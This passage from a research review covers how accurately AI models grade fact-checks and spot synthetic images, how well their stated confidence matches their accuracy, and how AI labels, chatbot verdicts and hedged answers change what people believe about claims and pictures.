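| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| o1 (a reasoning model) | 0.38 | Not tested | 0.91 | Not tested |

On its own, GPT-4o matched PolitiFact's exact grade for 27% of the statements. Always answering *False*, the most common grade in the sample, would have matched 31%. Models that reason at length before answering did only slightly better on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models a lot but not Google's, which almost never cited a source.

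The summaries raised macro F1 by 233% on average. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack the right information, not the ability to reason about it, but the experiment can't show this because a model could score well by finding the right summary and copying the grade. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the summary for the statement in question was among the six 98% of the time. Web search allowed a similar shortcut, since 46% of GPT-4o's answers with search linked to the PolitiFact article that had graded the statement. Copying a reliable fact check is useful, but it doesn't help with a claim that nobody has checked yet.

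Even with the answer supplied, GPT-4o with search and summaries identified only 64% of the statements with the lowest grade, *Pants on Fire*, though it was nearly always right when it used that label. It apparently gave many of the others the milder grade *False*. The crowd workers in the study by Soprano and colleagues couldn't reliably separate those two grades either.

The models could also answer "not enough information", but they used this option badly. They usually chose it for fewer than 10% of statements, and often not for the ones whose matching summary was missing.

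A grade can also change with the wording of the question. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 versions of the same instruction, some formal and some conversational, and had two small models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, use them to grade 1,200 PolitiFact statements. Liu first scored the answers by closeness, where 1 means an exact match and 0 means the opposite end of the scale. The wording hardly changed the average scores, which stayed between 0.755 and 0.770 for GPT-4o mini and between 0.692 and 0.721 for Llama.

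Liu takes this as a sign that the models are stable when a task depends on factual knowledge, even if they are often wrong. But it is easy to score well on closeness. The sample had 200 statements for each grade, so if the grades are evenly spaced, a program that always answered *Half True* would score 0.70, and Llama did barely better. When Liu counted only exact matches, the models were right about 30% of the time, and two versions of the instruction led to the same grade for only 46% to 71% of the statements. Someone who asked a model about the same claim twice, in slightly different words, would often have received different grades.

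## Does a model's stated confidence match how often it is right?

Most models that researchers have tested are overconfident on average, and their stated confidence is often a poor guide to which answers are wrong. This matters because a wrong verdict does less harm when the model expresses doubt about it. If an assistant is right about only three photographs in four, a user can still rely on its answers to some extent, provided it sounds sure about those three and doubtful about the fourth.

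### Measuring calibration

Calibration means much the same for stated confidence as for a detector's score: of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The usual summary of how far it falls short is the *expected calibration error*. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, use the standard method, which sorts the answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

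expected calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of answers in the band × gap between average confidence and accuracy)

Suppose an assistant judges 100 photographs and only ever states one of two levels of confidence (all figures invented):

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 0.20 |
| 70% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0.10 |

The error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16.

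Confidence can have a low calibration error without being useful. The assistant in the table is right 69 times in 100, so if it stated 69% confidence every time, its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report an AUC for confidence, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (ties count as half). The assistant scores 58%, compared with the 50% it would score if it always stated 69% or gave random confidence levels.

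### Three ways to get a number

The simplest way is to ask. The model writes a number or a word such as "likely" as part of its answer.

Another way to measure a model's confidence is to read its *token probabilities*. A model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and it calculates a probability for each possible next token before choosing one. If it gives "real" a probability of 0.6 and "fake" 0.2, its confidence in "real" is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with the letters of multiple-choice answers.

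The last way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times, perhaps in different words, and count the answers. If eight out of ten answers are "real", its confidence that the evidence is real is 80%.

*FESTA* (2025) describes the weaknesses of token probabilities and repeated sampling as measures of confidence. Token probabilities are often unavailable to outsiders, and training a model to follow instructions can make them less well calibrated. Repeated sampling fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. For example, a model that mistakes the 2019 photograph of Mill Street for a new one may do so in all ten samples.

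Token probabilities and stated confidence can also disagree. Dang and colleagues compared them in seven models on six sets of questions about images. On MMBench, a general set, GPT-4o's token probabilities had an AUC of 91% and its stated confidence 70%, though the stated confidence had a slightly lower calibration error (0.060 against 0.076). On a set of difficult professional questions, a small open model, InternVL2.5-4B, had an AUC of 32% with token probabilities and 78% with stated confidence. Combining signals may work better than choosing one. For text claims, *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) combined a model's internal certainty with the consistency of its reasoning, and got a lower calibration error than by asking the model how confident it was.

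### People and models on the same photographs

Unlike in those tests, Tan and colleagues asked whether an image was authentic. They used SLED-1400, their collection of evidence photographs, which includes receipts as well as damaged goods. GPT-4o described each of the 200 genuine photographs, and the six image generators used those descriptions to make the 1,200 synthetic counterparts.

The human judges were 136 adults who were not required to have forensic training. Each saw ten genuine and ten synthetic pictures, chose "real", "synthetic" or "unsure", and rated their confidence from 1 (guessing) to 7 (completely certain). Four models answered the same questions about all 1,400 pictures. The last column of the table gives the chance that a judge's answers rank a random synthetic picture as more suspicious than a random genuine one.

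| Judge | False alarms | Misses | Balanced accuracy | "Unsure" | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.8% | 34.6% | 64.8% | 5.4% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 42.2% | 78.9% | 0% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 46.2% | 76.9% | 0% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 67.8% | 66.1% | 0.6% | 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0% | 67.6% | 66.2% | 0% | 61% |

The models answered "unsure" only 9 times in 5,600, and all nine answers came from GPT-5.1 judging synthetic pictures. People answered "unsure" 146 times, mostly for genuine photographs.

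People and models also made different mistakes. People rejected 51% of the genuine receipts, often because of creases and warping that real receipts have, while Gemini 3 Flash judged 90% of all the receipts correctly. But all four models accepted a synthetic picture of burnt toast served with fresh tomatoes, with a confidence of 6 or 7. One participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food with good tomatoes. People were right and most of the models were wrong on 18.8% of the pictures, and the reverse was true on 10.4%.

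To compare confidence with accuracy, Tan and colleagues converted each rating *c* into a probability:

p = 0.5 + (c − 1) / 12

If a confidence rating of 1 is converted to 50% and a rating of 7 to 100%, people's average rating of 5.18 becomes 85%. They were right only 65% of the time, so they were overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.20. Their confidence was still informative, since accuracy rose from about 30% at a rating of 2 to 82% at a rating of 7.

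The models' average confidence ratings were between 6.4 and 6.8, or about 95% to 98%. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest calibration error of the four, 0.32, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL tied for the highest, 0.54. Accuracy also fell as confidence rose. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 65% at level 5 to 29% at level 7, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 91% at level 6 to 51% at level 7.

### How much of the overconfidence comes from the test

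The comparison is unfair to the models. Half of the pictures people saw were genuine, compared with only one in seven of the pictures the models saw. The models' only mistakes were accepting fakes, so a test with six fakes for each genuine photograph makes them look much worse than an even mix would.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving genuine and synthetic pictures equal weight. If the models' average confidence stayed between 95% and 98% in an even mix of the two, Gemini 3 Flash would be overconfident by 16 to 19 percentage points, Gemini 3 Pro by 18 to 21, and GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL by 29 to 32. People were overconfident by 20 points. The models are therefore overconfident, but by much less than the published errors suggest, and the two Gemini models were about as overconfident as people.

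The mix of genuine and synthetic pictures may also explain GPT-5.1's fall in accuracy. It gave 776 answers at level 7, about 225 of them right. If all 200 genuine photographs were among them, giving genuine and synthetic pictures equal weight would raise its accuracy at that level from 29% to about 69%, slightly above the 65% at level 5. Tan and colleagues don't report how many of the 200 were at that level, so the corrected figure could be anywhere between 29% and 69%. The same correction can't eliminate Gemini 3 Pro's fall, because it raises accuracy at level 7 to about 75% at most, still well below 91%.

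### Information that the stated confidence hides

The ranking column doesn't depend on the mix, and it matters most for graded verdicts. Tan and colleagues combined each verdict and its confidence into one scale of suspicion, from "real, 7" (least suspicious) through "real, 1" and "synthetic, 1" to "synthetic, 7" (most suspicious). On this scale, three of the four models ranked fakes above genuine photographs more often than people did. Tan and colleagues conclude that the models have useful information that isn't apparent from their stated confidence.

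Stated confidence clearly helped GPT-5.1 rank fakes above genuine photographs, but it helped the others less. Because no model rejected a genuine photograph, every fake that a model caught ranks above every genuine one. With verdicts alone, and ties counted as half, the ranking score equals the balanced accuracy. Compared with that baseline, confidence added about 9 points to GPT-5.1's score, 4 to people's, 2 to Gemini 3 Flash's and 1 to Gemini 3 Pro's, and it took 5 away from Qwen3-VL's. The Gemini models beat people almost entirely because of their verdicts.

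GPT-5.1 accepted two thirds of the fakes, but it tended to be less sure of them than of the genuine photographs it accepted. A bare "real" leaves out that difference. "Real, 7 out of 7" is misleading, because readers will take a 7 as near certainty when it only means "less suspicious than a 5". With enough examples known to be genuine or fake, a developer could convert each combination of verdict and rating into a probability, as with a detector's raw score. The daughter would then see something like "60% likely to be a genuine photograph", which is a less confident but more accurate answer than a 7.

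### Confidence about fake documents

For documents and screenshots, most models' confidence was nearly useless for separating real from fake. *SYNCRED-BENCH* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 synthetic notices, receipts, news pages and similar items, all made with GPT Image 2, and 450 genuine ones. Each model classified each image as AI-made or genuine and gave a confidence between 0 and 1. On average, the models detected 31.2% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 17.1% of the genuine images.

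Someone who wants to avoid false accusations might act only on a model's most confident flags. The researchers simulated this by raising the required confidence until a model flagged no more than 5% of the genuine images. Average detection fell to 10.5%, and most models scored far below that. Four models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) were already under the 5% limit and kept their original scores, up to 69.5% for Opus. The other eleven fell from an average of 29% to less than 1%. GPT-4o fell from 20.7% to zero, which means it flagged more than 5% of the genuine images with at least as much confidence as its most confident correct flag.

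Part of the fall may occur because models use only a few confidence values. If a model attaches 0.95 to nearly every flag, any threshold above 0.95 discards nearly all of them at once. But a user who sees 0.95 on nearly every flag also can't use the number to tell which flags are more likely to be right.

The models could report equally high confidence when they accepted a fake. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a confidence of 0.97 that a synthetic picture of a conference-room screen was a real photograph, citing the projector glare and the heads of the audience. Twenty students who judged a sample of the images caught 60.2% of the fakes and rejected 35.8% of the genuine ones, with an average confidence of 3.64 out of 5. Their accuracy at each level of confidence isn't reported, so it is unclear whether they were less confident when they were wrong.

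### Does confidence respond to the evidence?

A model's confidence should fall when an image becomes harder to read. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) gradually added noise to the part of an image that contained the answer. Accuracy fell sharply, but the model's confidence, calculated from token probabilities, hardly changed.

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, found much the same with stated confidence. Two small models had to name the food in photographs that Ferdous had blurred, compressed, tilted or darkened. One of them, Qwen2-VL-2B, stated an average confidence of between 87% and 90% in every condition, even when severe darkness cut its accuracy from 99% to 22%. Under milder damage, its token probabilities were better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.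 In strong glare, where it made 13 mistakes in 100, they had an AUC of 91%, compared with 69% for stated confidence. In the dark their AUC was only 62%, so neither measure would be much help with a flood filmed at night. The test used only 100 photographs per condition, and some of the results rest on a single mistake.

Models also seem to be less well calibrated on images than on text. Xuan and colleagues gave models the same problems in both forms, such as a mathematical function shown as a graph or as an equation. GPT-4.1's calibration error was 0.22 with images and 0.13 with text. OpenAI's o3, which can use the image while it reasons, was the exception, with errors of 0.04 with images and 0.08 with text. Most models in the study had errors above 0.25 on most visual tasks, while o3's were usually far lower, so severe overconfidence about images isn't inevitable.

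Newer models may also be doing better on portraits. Kim and colleagues describe confidence as inflated in the models they tested in June 2026 and improving in the best ones from July. They also found that people who were more confident that they could spot AI portraits tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.38. This compares different people, so it doesn't show that anyone knew which of their own answers were wrong.

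Training can lower the calibration error without fixing the underlying problem. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines *VL-Calibration* (2026), a method that trains a model to state separate confidences for what it sees and how it reasons. The method cut the average error of an 8-billion-parameter model from 0.402 to 0.081. Yet when the researchers blocked the trained model's access to its own reasoning, its confidence usually rose slightly. In a smaller version, confidence did not consistently fall after phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck".

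Yang, Han and colleagues suspect that such models learn how often they are right about each type of question, and state that figure without checking the particular case. Most of their tests involved mathematics and diagrams. An assistant that did this with photographs might state 65% for every flood picture and be well calibrated, but the daughter would learn nothing about her own picture from that figure.

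Stated confidence can fail on difficult questions, where people most need a warning. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) tested five recent models on written medical questions. On an easier set, Qwen3.7-Plus's confidence had an AUC of 87%. On specialist questions, the five models' AUCs ranged from 41% to 61%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had the lowest, tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

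### Small models are sure and large ones hesitate

The largest studies of model confidence in fact-checking tasks use text claims. *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 5,000 claims in 47 languages that professional fact-checkers had already assessed. The smaller models were less accurate than the larger ones but more confident. Organisations with little money tend to use the smaller models, so they may get less accurate answers stated with more confidence.

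*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) supports earlier findings that a model's size has almost no effect on how well it abstains when it should, and that training it to reason makes abstention worse. This may partly explain why the models in SLED-1400 almost never chose "unsure".

Withholding verdicts can also reduce the number of claims a model judges correctly. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), five models judged 61,514 claims as true or false, or gave no verdict. GPT-4o was right in 73% of its verdicts but gave none for 43% of the claims. The small Llama 3.1 8B was right in 64% of its verdicts and gave none for 10% of the claims. Over all the claims, Llama therefore gave more right verdicts than GPT-4o (57% against 42%), but also about twice as many wrong ones (32% against 15%).

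## What do people infer from an AI label or a flat verdict?

If a platform correctly labels the Varnley picture "AI-generated", the label answers one of the daughter's four questions, whether a camera recorded the scene. Experiments suggest that some people also read such a label as a judgment on whether the event happened, and that some read the absence of a label as a sign that it did.

### Labels on true and false claims

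Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested this with 1,354 adults in the United States and the EU. Each person saw 24 imitation social media posts with a picture and a caption. Half of the captions were true and half false, and each kind had equal numbers of AI-generated and human-made pictures. Among the posts with AI pictures, one falsely claimed that a mob of migrants had stormed a hospital in Birmingham, and another correctly announced that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of *Wednesday*. People answered a yes-or-no question about each claim.

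One group saw no labels. A second saw "AI-Generated" on all twelve AI pictures and on nothing else. For a third group, two of the six posts of each kind were mislabeled, so some AI pictures had no label and some human-made pictures had one.

Crossing the two factors can distinguish three possible effects of labels. Labels might make people think harder about every post, make them think harder only about labelled ones, or simply serve as a sign that a claim is false. Each effect would produce a different pattern in how often people judge the claims correctly. The last column compares both groups that saw labels with the group that saw none.

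| Post | If people think harder about every post | If they think harder about labelled posts | If they take a label to mean "false" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI picture | Better | Better | Better | Better, 84.9% right against 82.1% |
| True claim, AI picture | Better | Better | Worse | Worse, by about 5 points |
| False claim, human-made picture | Better | No change | Worse | Worse, by about 3 points |
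| True claim, human-made picture | Better | No change | Better | No clear change |

Höltervennhoff and colleagues give percentages only for the first row. The other two changes are estimates from the odds ratios in their statistical model, and both were statistically significant (z = −4.22 and −3.15).

All three explanations predict the result in the first row, but the second row helps distinguish between them. If the label had prompted people to think about Lady Gaga's television plans, they should have judged that claim better, but they became more likely to reject it. The third row is the most worrying for fact-checkers, because a false claim with a human-made picture is often a genuine photograph with a false caption. A correct labelling system would leave the 2019 photograph of Mill Street unlabelled, and people would then be slightly more likely to believe that it showed this morning's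 flood.

Labels did not improve people's overall ability to separate true claims from false ones. The usual measure of this is

d′ = z(share of true claims believed) − z(share of false claims believed)

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, and 0 means that someone can't tell the two apart. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. That difference is tiny and only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), so it is safer to conclude that labels didn't help than that they did harm.

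The study's design kept the labels from helping much. Half of the claims with AI pictures were true, so a label had a likelihood ratio of 1 and gave no information about whether a claim was true. On a real platform, a realistic AI picture presented as news may well accompany a false claim more often than a true one, and distrusting the claim would then be sensible. The researchers couldn't find enough true posts with AI pictures, so they made some by rewriting the captions of false ones. They had also told participants that the task was to identify posts with false claims, which may have encouraged some to treat the label as a hint.

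The loss in the third row is harder to dismiss. With labels, people gave about three more correct answers per hundred judgements of false claims with AI pictures, but about three fewer per hundred for false claims with human-made pictures. The gain and loss roughly cancel out if the two kinds of post are equally common. In the count by Dufour and colleagues, which ended in 2023, genuine images in a false context were more common than AI images.

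People relied on the labels even though they doubted them. In the group that saw only correct labels, 67.3% thought they had noticed an unlabeled AI picture, and 48.9% thought a human-made picture had been labeled as AI by mistake. When the researchers removed the label from some AI pictures, people became more likely to believe the claims, whether true or false. Wrong labels on human-made pictures had no clear effect, but each person saw only four of them.

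In earlier group discussions with 18 other people, one participant praised labels because "you don't have to question yourself whether something is real or not". In the survey, 75.7% of participants also wanted labels on real platforms.

### The implied truth effect

The extra belief in unlabelled false claims resembles the *implied truth effect*, which Pennycook and colleagues described in 2020. When the researchers put warnings on some false headlines, people rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate, apparently because they assumed someone had checked those and found nothing wrong.

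Some extra trust in content without a label can be reasonable. If fact-checkers put warnings mainly on false headlines, a headline without a warning is somewhat more likely to be true. Similarly, a missing watermark is slight evidence that a picture is genuine.

In practice, the absence of a warning label can be very weak evidence that a post is true. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check? True!*, collected 47,899 requests in which users of X asked Grok to verify a post, and checked whether each post also displayed a Community Note. A note appeared on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. If Grok's verdicts were right, the absence of a note is 98.4 / 93.0, or about 1.06, times as probable for a true post as for a false one. Seeing no note should therefore raise a reader's belief that a post is true from 50% to about 51%.

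X's rules make the absence of a note even harder to interpret. Contributors can write a note confirming that a post is accurate, but X doesn't display it. They wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in this sample. Readers therefore can't tell a post that contributors checked and supported from one that nobody checked.

People can also treat a missing AI label as evidence about whether a claim is true. Unlike a missing fact-checker's warning, which is at least weak evidence about the claim, a missing AI label is weak evidence only about how someone made the picture. First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* had already asked whether labelling some AI media would create an "implied un-manipulated effect", leading people to assume that unlabelled media was not manipulated. The results from Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people can go further and infer that the event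 in an unlabelled picture happened.

This spillover may not happen everywhere. Altay and Gilardi found none when they put AI labels on written headlines. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that pictures may work differently from text. They also offer another explanation for their result, that labels draw people's attention to AI and away from older kinds of deception. Their experiment can't tell this explanation apart from implied truth.

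### What "AI-generated", "manipulated" and "deepfake" mean to people

One possible explanation is that people misunderstand the label. Epstein, Fang, Arechar and Rand asked people which kinds of content various labels described. According to MIT Sloan, people most closely associated "AI generated" and "AI manipulated" with content made using AI, and "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it.

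Dropping "AI" from "AI manipulated" changes the label's meaning from how someone made a picture to whether it deceives. For the sharpened photograph of the pilot in Kuwait, "AI manipulated" would be accurate, while "manipulated" would suggest to many people that the scene was false. Technology companies have had similar trouble with milder words. Meta replaced its label "Made with AI" with "AI Info" after users complained that it appeared on their genuine photographs.

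But misunderstanding the words can't be the whole explanation. Höltervennhoff and colleagues chose the label "AI-Generated" because Epstein and colleagues had found that people understood it, yet the label still affected belief in the claims. People can know what a label means and still draw a further conclusion from it. For instance, they might reasonably wonder why anyone with a true story would illustrate it with an invented picture. Feng and colleagues found a related confusion with provenance records, where people mixed up the credibility of the record with that of the media it described.

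*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared process labels, which explain how someone made the content, with harm labels, which warn that it could mislead. Labels generally reduced belief in the posts, and the results suggest that blunt harm labels such as "False" may work better than a neutral "AI-generated". However, every picture in the experiments was both AI-generated and misleading, which is the first row of the table above, where more careful thinking and automatic distrust give the same result. The experiments therefore can't show how a process label affects belief in a true claim. A harm label is closer to what the daughter wants to know, but somebody has to investigate the flood before applying it.

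Results for written content are mixed. Altay and Gilardi found that an AI label reduced trust in headlines, even when they were true or written by a person, because readers assumed that AI had written the whole text. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that labels did not make messages less persuasive. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which AI labels made false science posts more credible and true ones less so. The increase for false posts is the opposite of what Höltervennhoff and colleagues found with pictures. Perhaps some readers trust AI to get facts right in writing but not to produce accurate pictures, though none of these studies tested that.

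### Flat verdicts from Grok and Perplexity

Unlike a label, a chatbot's verdict is something a user has asked for. The February 2026 version of *@Grok Is This True?* reports that requests to verify a post made up 7.6% of all interactions with Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time on a sample of 100 posts, and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. The two bots gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both rated. For 13.6%, one bot called the claim true and the other false.

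The gap between Grok and the fact-checkers may be smaller than those figures suggest. Wack and Warren report that a September 2026 revision reduced the number of requests from about 1.67 million to 1.56 million and used 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Part of the improvement may come from testing a different version of Grok, since the February paper found higher agreement for versions used through the developer interface than for the public bot. In both the February paper and the revision, the fact-checkers disagreed with each other on more than a third of the ratings, so a flat "true" or "false" often hides disagreement among professionals.

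In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, *@Grok Is This True?* found that fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. People's responses differed by party when they knew a verdict came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Republicans were also much more likely than Democrats to send their requests to Grok, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. People therefore judged the source as well as the verdict, at least when the source was a bot with a political reputation.

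It is unclear which party responds more to AI fact-checks in general. University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes an experiment in two countries in which AI fact-checks worked mostly on progressives. An LSE USAPP blog article (2025) reports that AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement with posts endorsing Donald Trump's statements. The two results may not conflict, because engagement is not the same as belief and fact-checks of Trump are a special case.

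### What people do with Grok's replies

Most people who ask Grok for a verdict want to know whether a claim is true. Wack and Warren classified nearly 90% of the answered requests as disputes over a fact, and only 5% as disputes over whether an image or video was authentic. The true share of authenticity disputes is probably higher, because they searched for phrases such as "is this true" but not for "is this real". Still, the figures suggest that an answer about the picture could easily miss the point of the question. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so users also had little help in checking what a verdict was based on.

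Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months on X. About 18% were requests for verification. More than three quarters of users asked Grok something only once, and the typical reply had 44 views and no likes, replies or reposts. A wrong verdict would therefore usually mislead few people other than the person who asked. Bobek and colleagues didn't measure whether users trusted the replies, and a user who never came back may have been satisfied, disappointed or only curious.

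Other users argue with the bot or use it against each other. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues sorted 41,735 exchanges from late 2025 by the role that users gave Grok. In 11.2% it was a "truth arbiter", a role that included questions such as "is this real?" and whether a picture was AI-generated. In 19.4% it was an "advocate", which users called on to support something they had already said, and in 12.2% it was an "adversary" whose answer they disputed. An advocate's verdict is useful in an argument even if it answers a slightly different question from the one being argued about. Someone who had insisted that Varnley was dry could post Grok's "not real" about the 2019 photograph as though it proved them right.

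People may also accept a correction more readily when it comes from a bot, or at least be less likely to attack the person who posted it. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 made through Grok. Personal attacks followed 72% of the corrections people wrote themselves and none of those made through Grok. The people who chose to involve Grok may have been more polite or had calmer opponents, and fewer insults don't show that anyone believed the correction. Mei and colleagues also found many users who directed their abuse at Grok.

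### Does a verdict on the picture become a verdict on the event?

The experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that a label about a picture's origin can change belief in the claim beside it. But most people didn't treat the label as settling whether the claim was true. Belief in the true claims with labelled AI pictures fell by roughly a tenth, whereas it would have fallen to zero if everyone had read the label as "false".

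A chatbot's flat "no" could have a larger effect, because it sounds like a reply to the daughter's question about the flood. The experiment in *@Grok Is This True?* measured whether fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, so it can't show whether people treat a verdict about a picture as a verdict about an event. A direct test would give people that flat "no" about a misdated photograph and then ask whether the street had flooded today. Another group could see the same verdict with a sentence explaining that it concerns only the photograph. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend that platforms give this kind of explanation with AI labels, but they did not test whether it works.

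## Do people judge better when the answer is graded or uncertain?

On present evidence, people don't reliably judge better when an AI system's answer is graded or uncertain. Such answers change how far people follow the system, but in most experiments they haven't made people's final judgements more accurate, and in one they made people more likely to believe false news. Most of these experiments used text. In several, the uncertainty the system reported was unrelated to whether its answer was right, so paying attention to it couldn't have improved anyone's judgement.

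### Uncertain answers about false headlines

The strongest evidence against uncertain answers comes from *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true, each with a picture. About half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it. Some participants saw only the headlines, while others also saw the reply ChatGPT 3.5 had given when asked whether each headline was likely to be true. The last column compares these two groups.

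| Headline | ChatGPT's answer | Number of headlines | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | No significant change |
| True | Unsure | 13 | No significant change |
| True | False | 4 | Down 12.8 points |
| False | Unsure | 2 | Up 9.1 points |
| False | False | 18 | No significant change |

Over all 40 headlines, ChatGPT's answers did not improve *discernment*, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Discernment fell by 4.5 points, which could easily be chance. Another group read fact checks written by people, which opened with a flat statement such as "The above claim is True", and their discernment rose by 18 points.

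The experiment can't show how much of the 18 points came from the flat wording, because the two sets of fact checks differed in more than their wording. The human ones gave the right verdict every time, whereas ChatGPT was right about 21 headlines, wrong about four and unsure about 15. The human ones also told readers whether the publisher was trustworthy.

The 9-point rise comes from only two false headlines, and another pair might have given a different result. With the margin of error, the rise could be anywhere from about 2 to 16 points.

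ChatGPT also expressed its uncertainty poorly. When unsure, it typically began with "It is possible that" and then wrote that it had no information on whether the event had happened. It gave no probability, and participants never saw the label "unsure", which three of the researchers assigned afterwards. The three did not always agree on which answers should get that label (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79). Some participants may have taken "it is possible" as mild support. Others may have noticed that ChatGPT called most of the false headlines false and assumed that the remaining two had passed a check, much as people do with posts that carry no warning.

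Someone who knew ChatGPT's record would have been right to believe the "unsure" headlines more. ChatGPT was unsure about 65% of the true headlines and 10% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of 6.5 in favour of true. With equal numbers of true and false headlines, an "unsure" headline had an 87% chance of being true. Participants had no way of knowing this, but would have known if they had been given the probability.

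It is also doubtful that a forced yes or no would have done better. ChatGPT's two "unsure" answers about false headlines raised belief in them by about 18 points in total, while each true headline it wrongly called false lost nearly 13 points of belief. If ChatGPT had been forced to choose and had called just two of the 13 true headlines it was unsure about false, those errors would have done more harm than the two "unsure" answers, provided the effects carried over to other headlines. Of the seven true headlines it did judge, it called four false. This estimate leaves out any benefit from correct "true" answers, but the three that ChatGPT gave had no clear effect on belief.

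The answers date from March 2023, and ChatGPT could not search for recent news. A current assistant would probably be unsure about far fewer true headlines. The way people respond to a vague answer is less likely to have changed.

Another group could choose whether to open ChatGPT's answers, which is closer to how people use an assistant. Their discernment hardly changed either. Those who opened an answer were more likely to believe false headlines than those who didn't, even when ChatGPT had correctly labeled the headline false. They may have opened answers about headlines they already believed, so this doesn't show that the answers misled them.

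### Truth scales

Studies of the rating scales that professional fact-checkers use seem to conflict at first. *Fact-Checking* (Walter, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) combined 30 studies of political fact checks with 20,963 participants. On average, fact checks made beliefs more accurate by 0.29 standard deviations, so the typical person who read one had more accurate beliefs than about 61% of people who hadn't. The effect was weaker when the fact check used a "truth scale", a graphic that places the claim somewhere between true and false, and when it refuted only part of a claim.

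Amazeen, Thorson and colleagues (2018), in *Correcting Political and Consumer Misperceptions*, tested scales by giving people corrections with and without one. Scales made the corrections more effective in some conditions and did not provoke a partisan backlash. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, the scale helped with non-political claims but made no difference for political ones. People generally preferred the corrections that had a scale.

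In a third experiment, in 2019, 511 people in Hong Kong read the same news article and then a correction that called the article "half false", called it "entirely false" or gave no verdict. There was some sign that the correction backfired among people who had disagreed with the article. These people viewed the issue more positively after the "half false" verdict than after the "entirely false" one.

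These results conflict less than they seem to. Walter and colleagues compared different studies, and those with scales may have differed in other ways, such as correcting harder claims. Their result also covers only political claims, for which Amazeen and colleagues found no benefit from a scale. The scale in the 2018 experiment marked the claim as false, so it was a flat verdict with a picture. Its success on consumer claims is therefore evidence for making a verdict easy to see, but little evidence about middle grades.

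The Hong Kong experiment included a middle grade, but its result is about people's view of the issue, not how accurately they judged the article. "Half false" may have just annoyed people less. If an article is entirely false, a grade that understates the problem isn't an improvement, even if it makes readers feel better about the issue.

None of the three shows whether people judge more accurately when the correct answer is a middle grade, as it would be for the photograph of Mill Street with the water raised.

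### When the assistant sounds unsure

A tone of voice is the simplest way for a chatbot to grade its answer. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, gave 304 people a series of factual claims and opinions. People moved a slider to show how likely each factual claim was to be true, or how far they agreed with each opinion. They then read an AI system's answer and moved the slider again. The researchers wrote the answers in three tones, with the same content:

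- **Hedged**, with phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "I believe it might be". People moved 10.6 points towards the AI's position on average.
- **Neutral**, with no comment on certainty. People moved 15.6 points.
- **Assertive**, with words such as "undoubtedly". People moved 13.2 points.

Hedging also made people more likely to move away from the AI's position. This happened after 22.7% of the hedged answers, compared with about 17.5% of the others. Morrison and colleagues found a similar reaction to "weak" forensic evidence.

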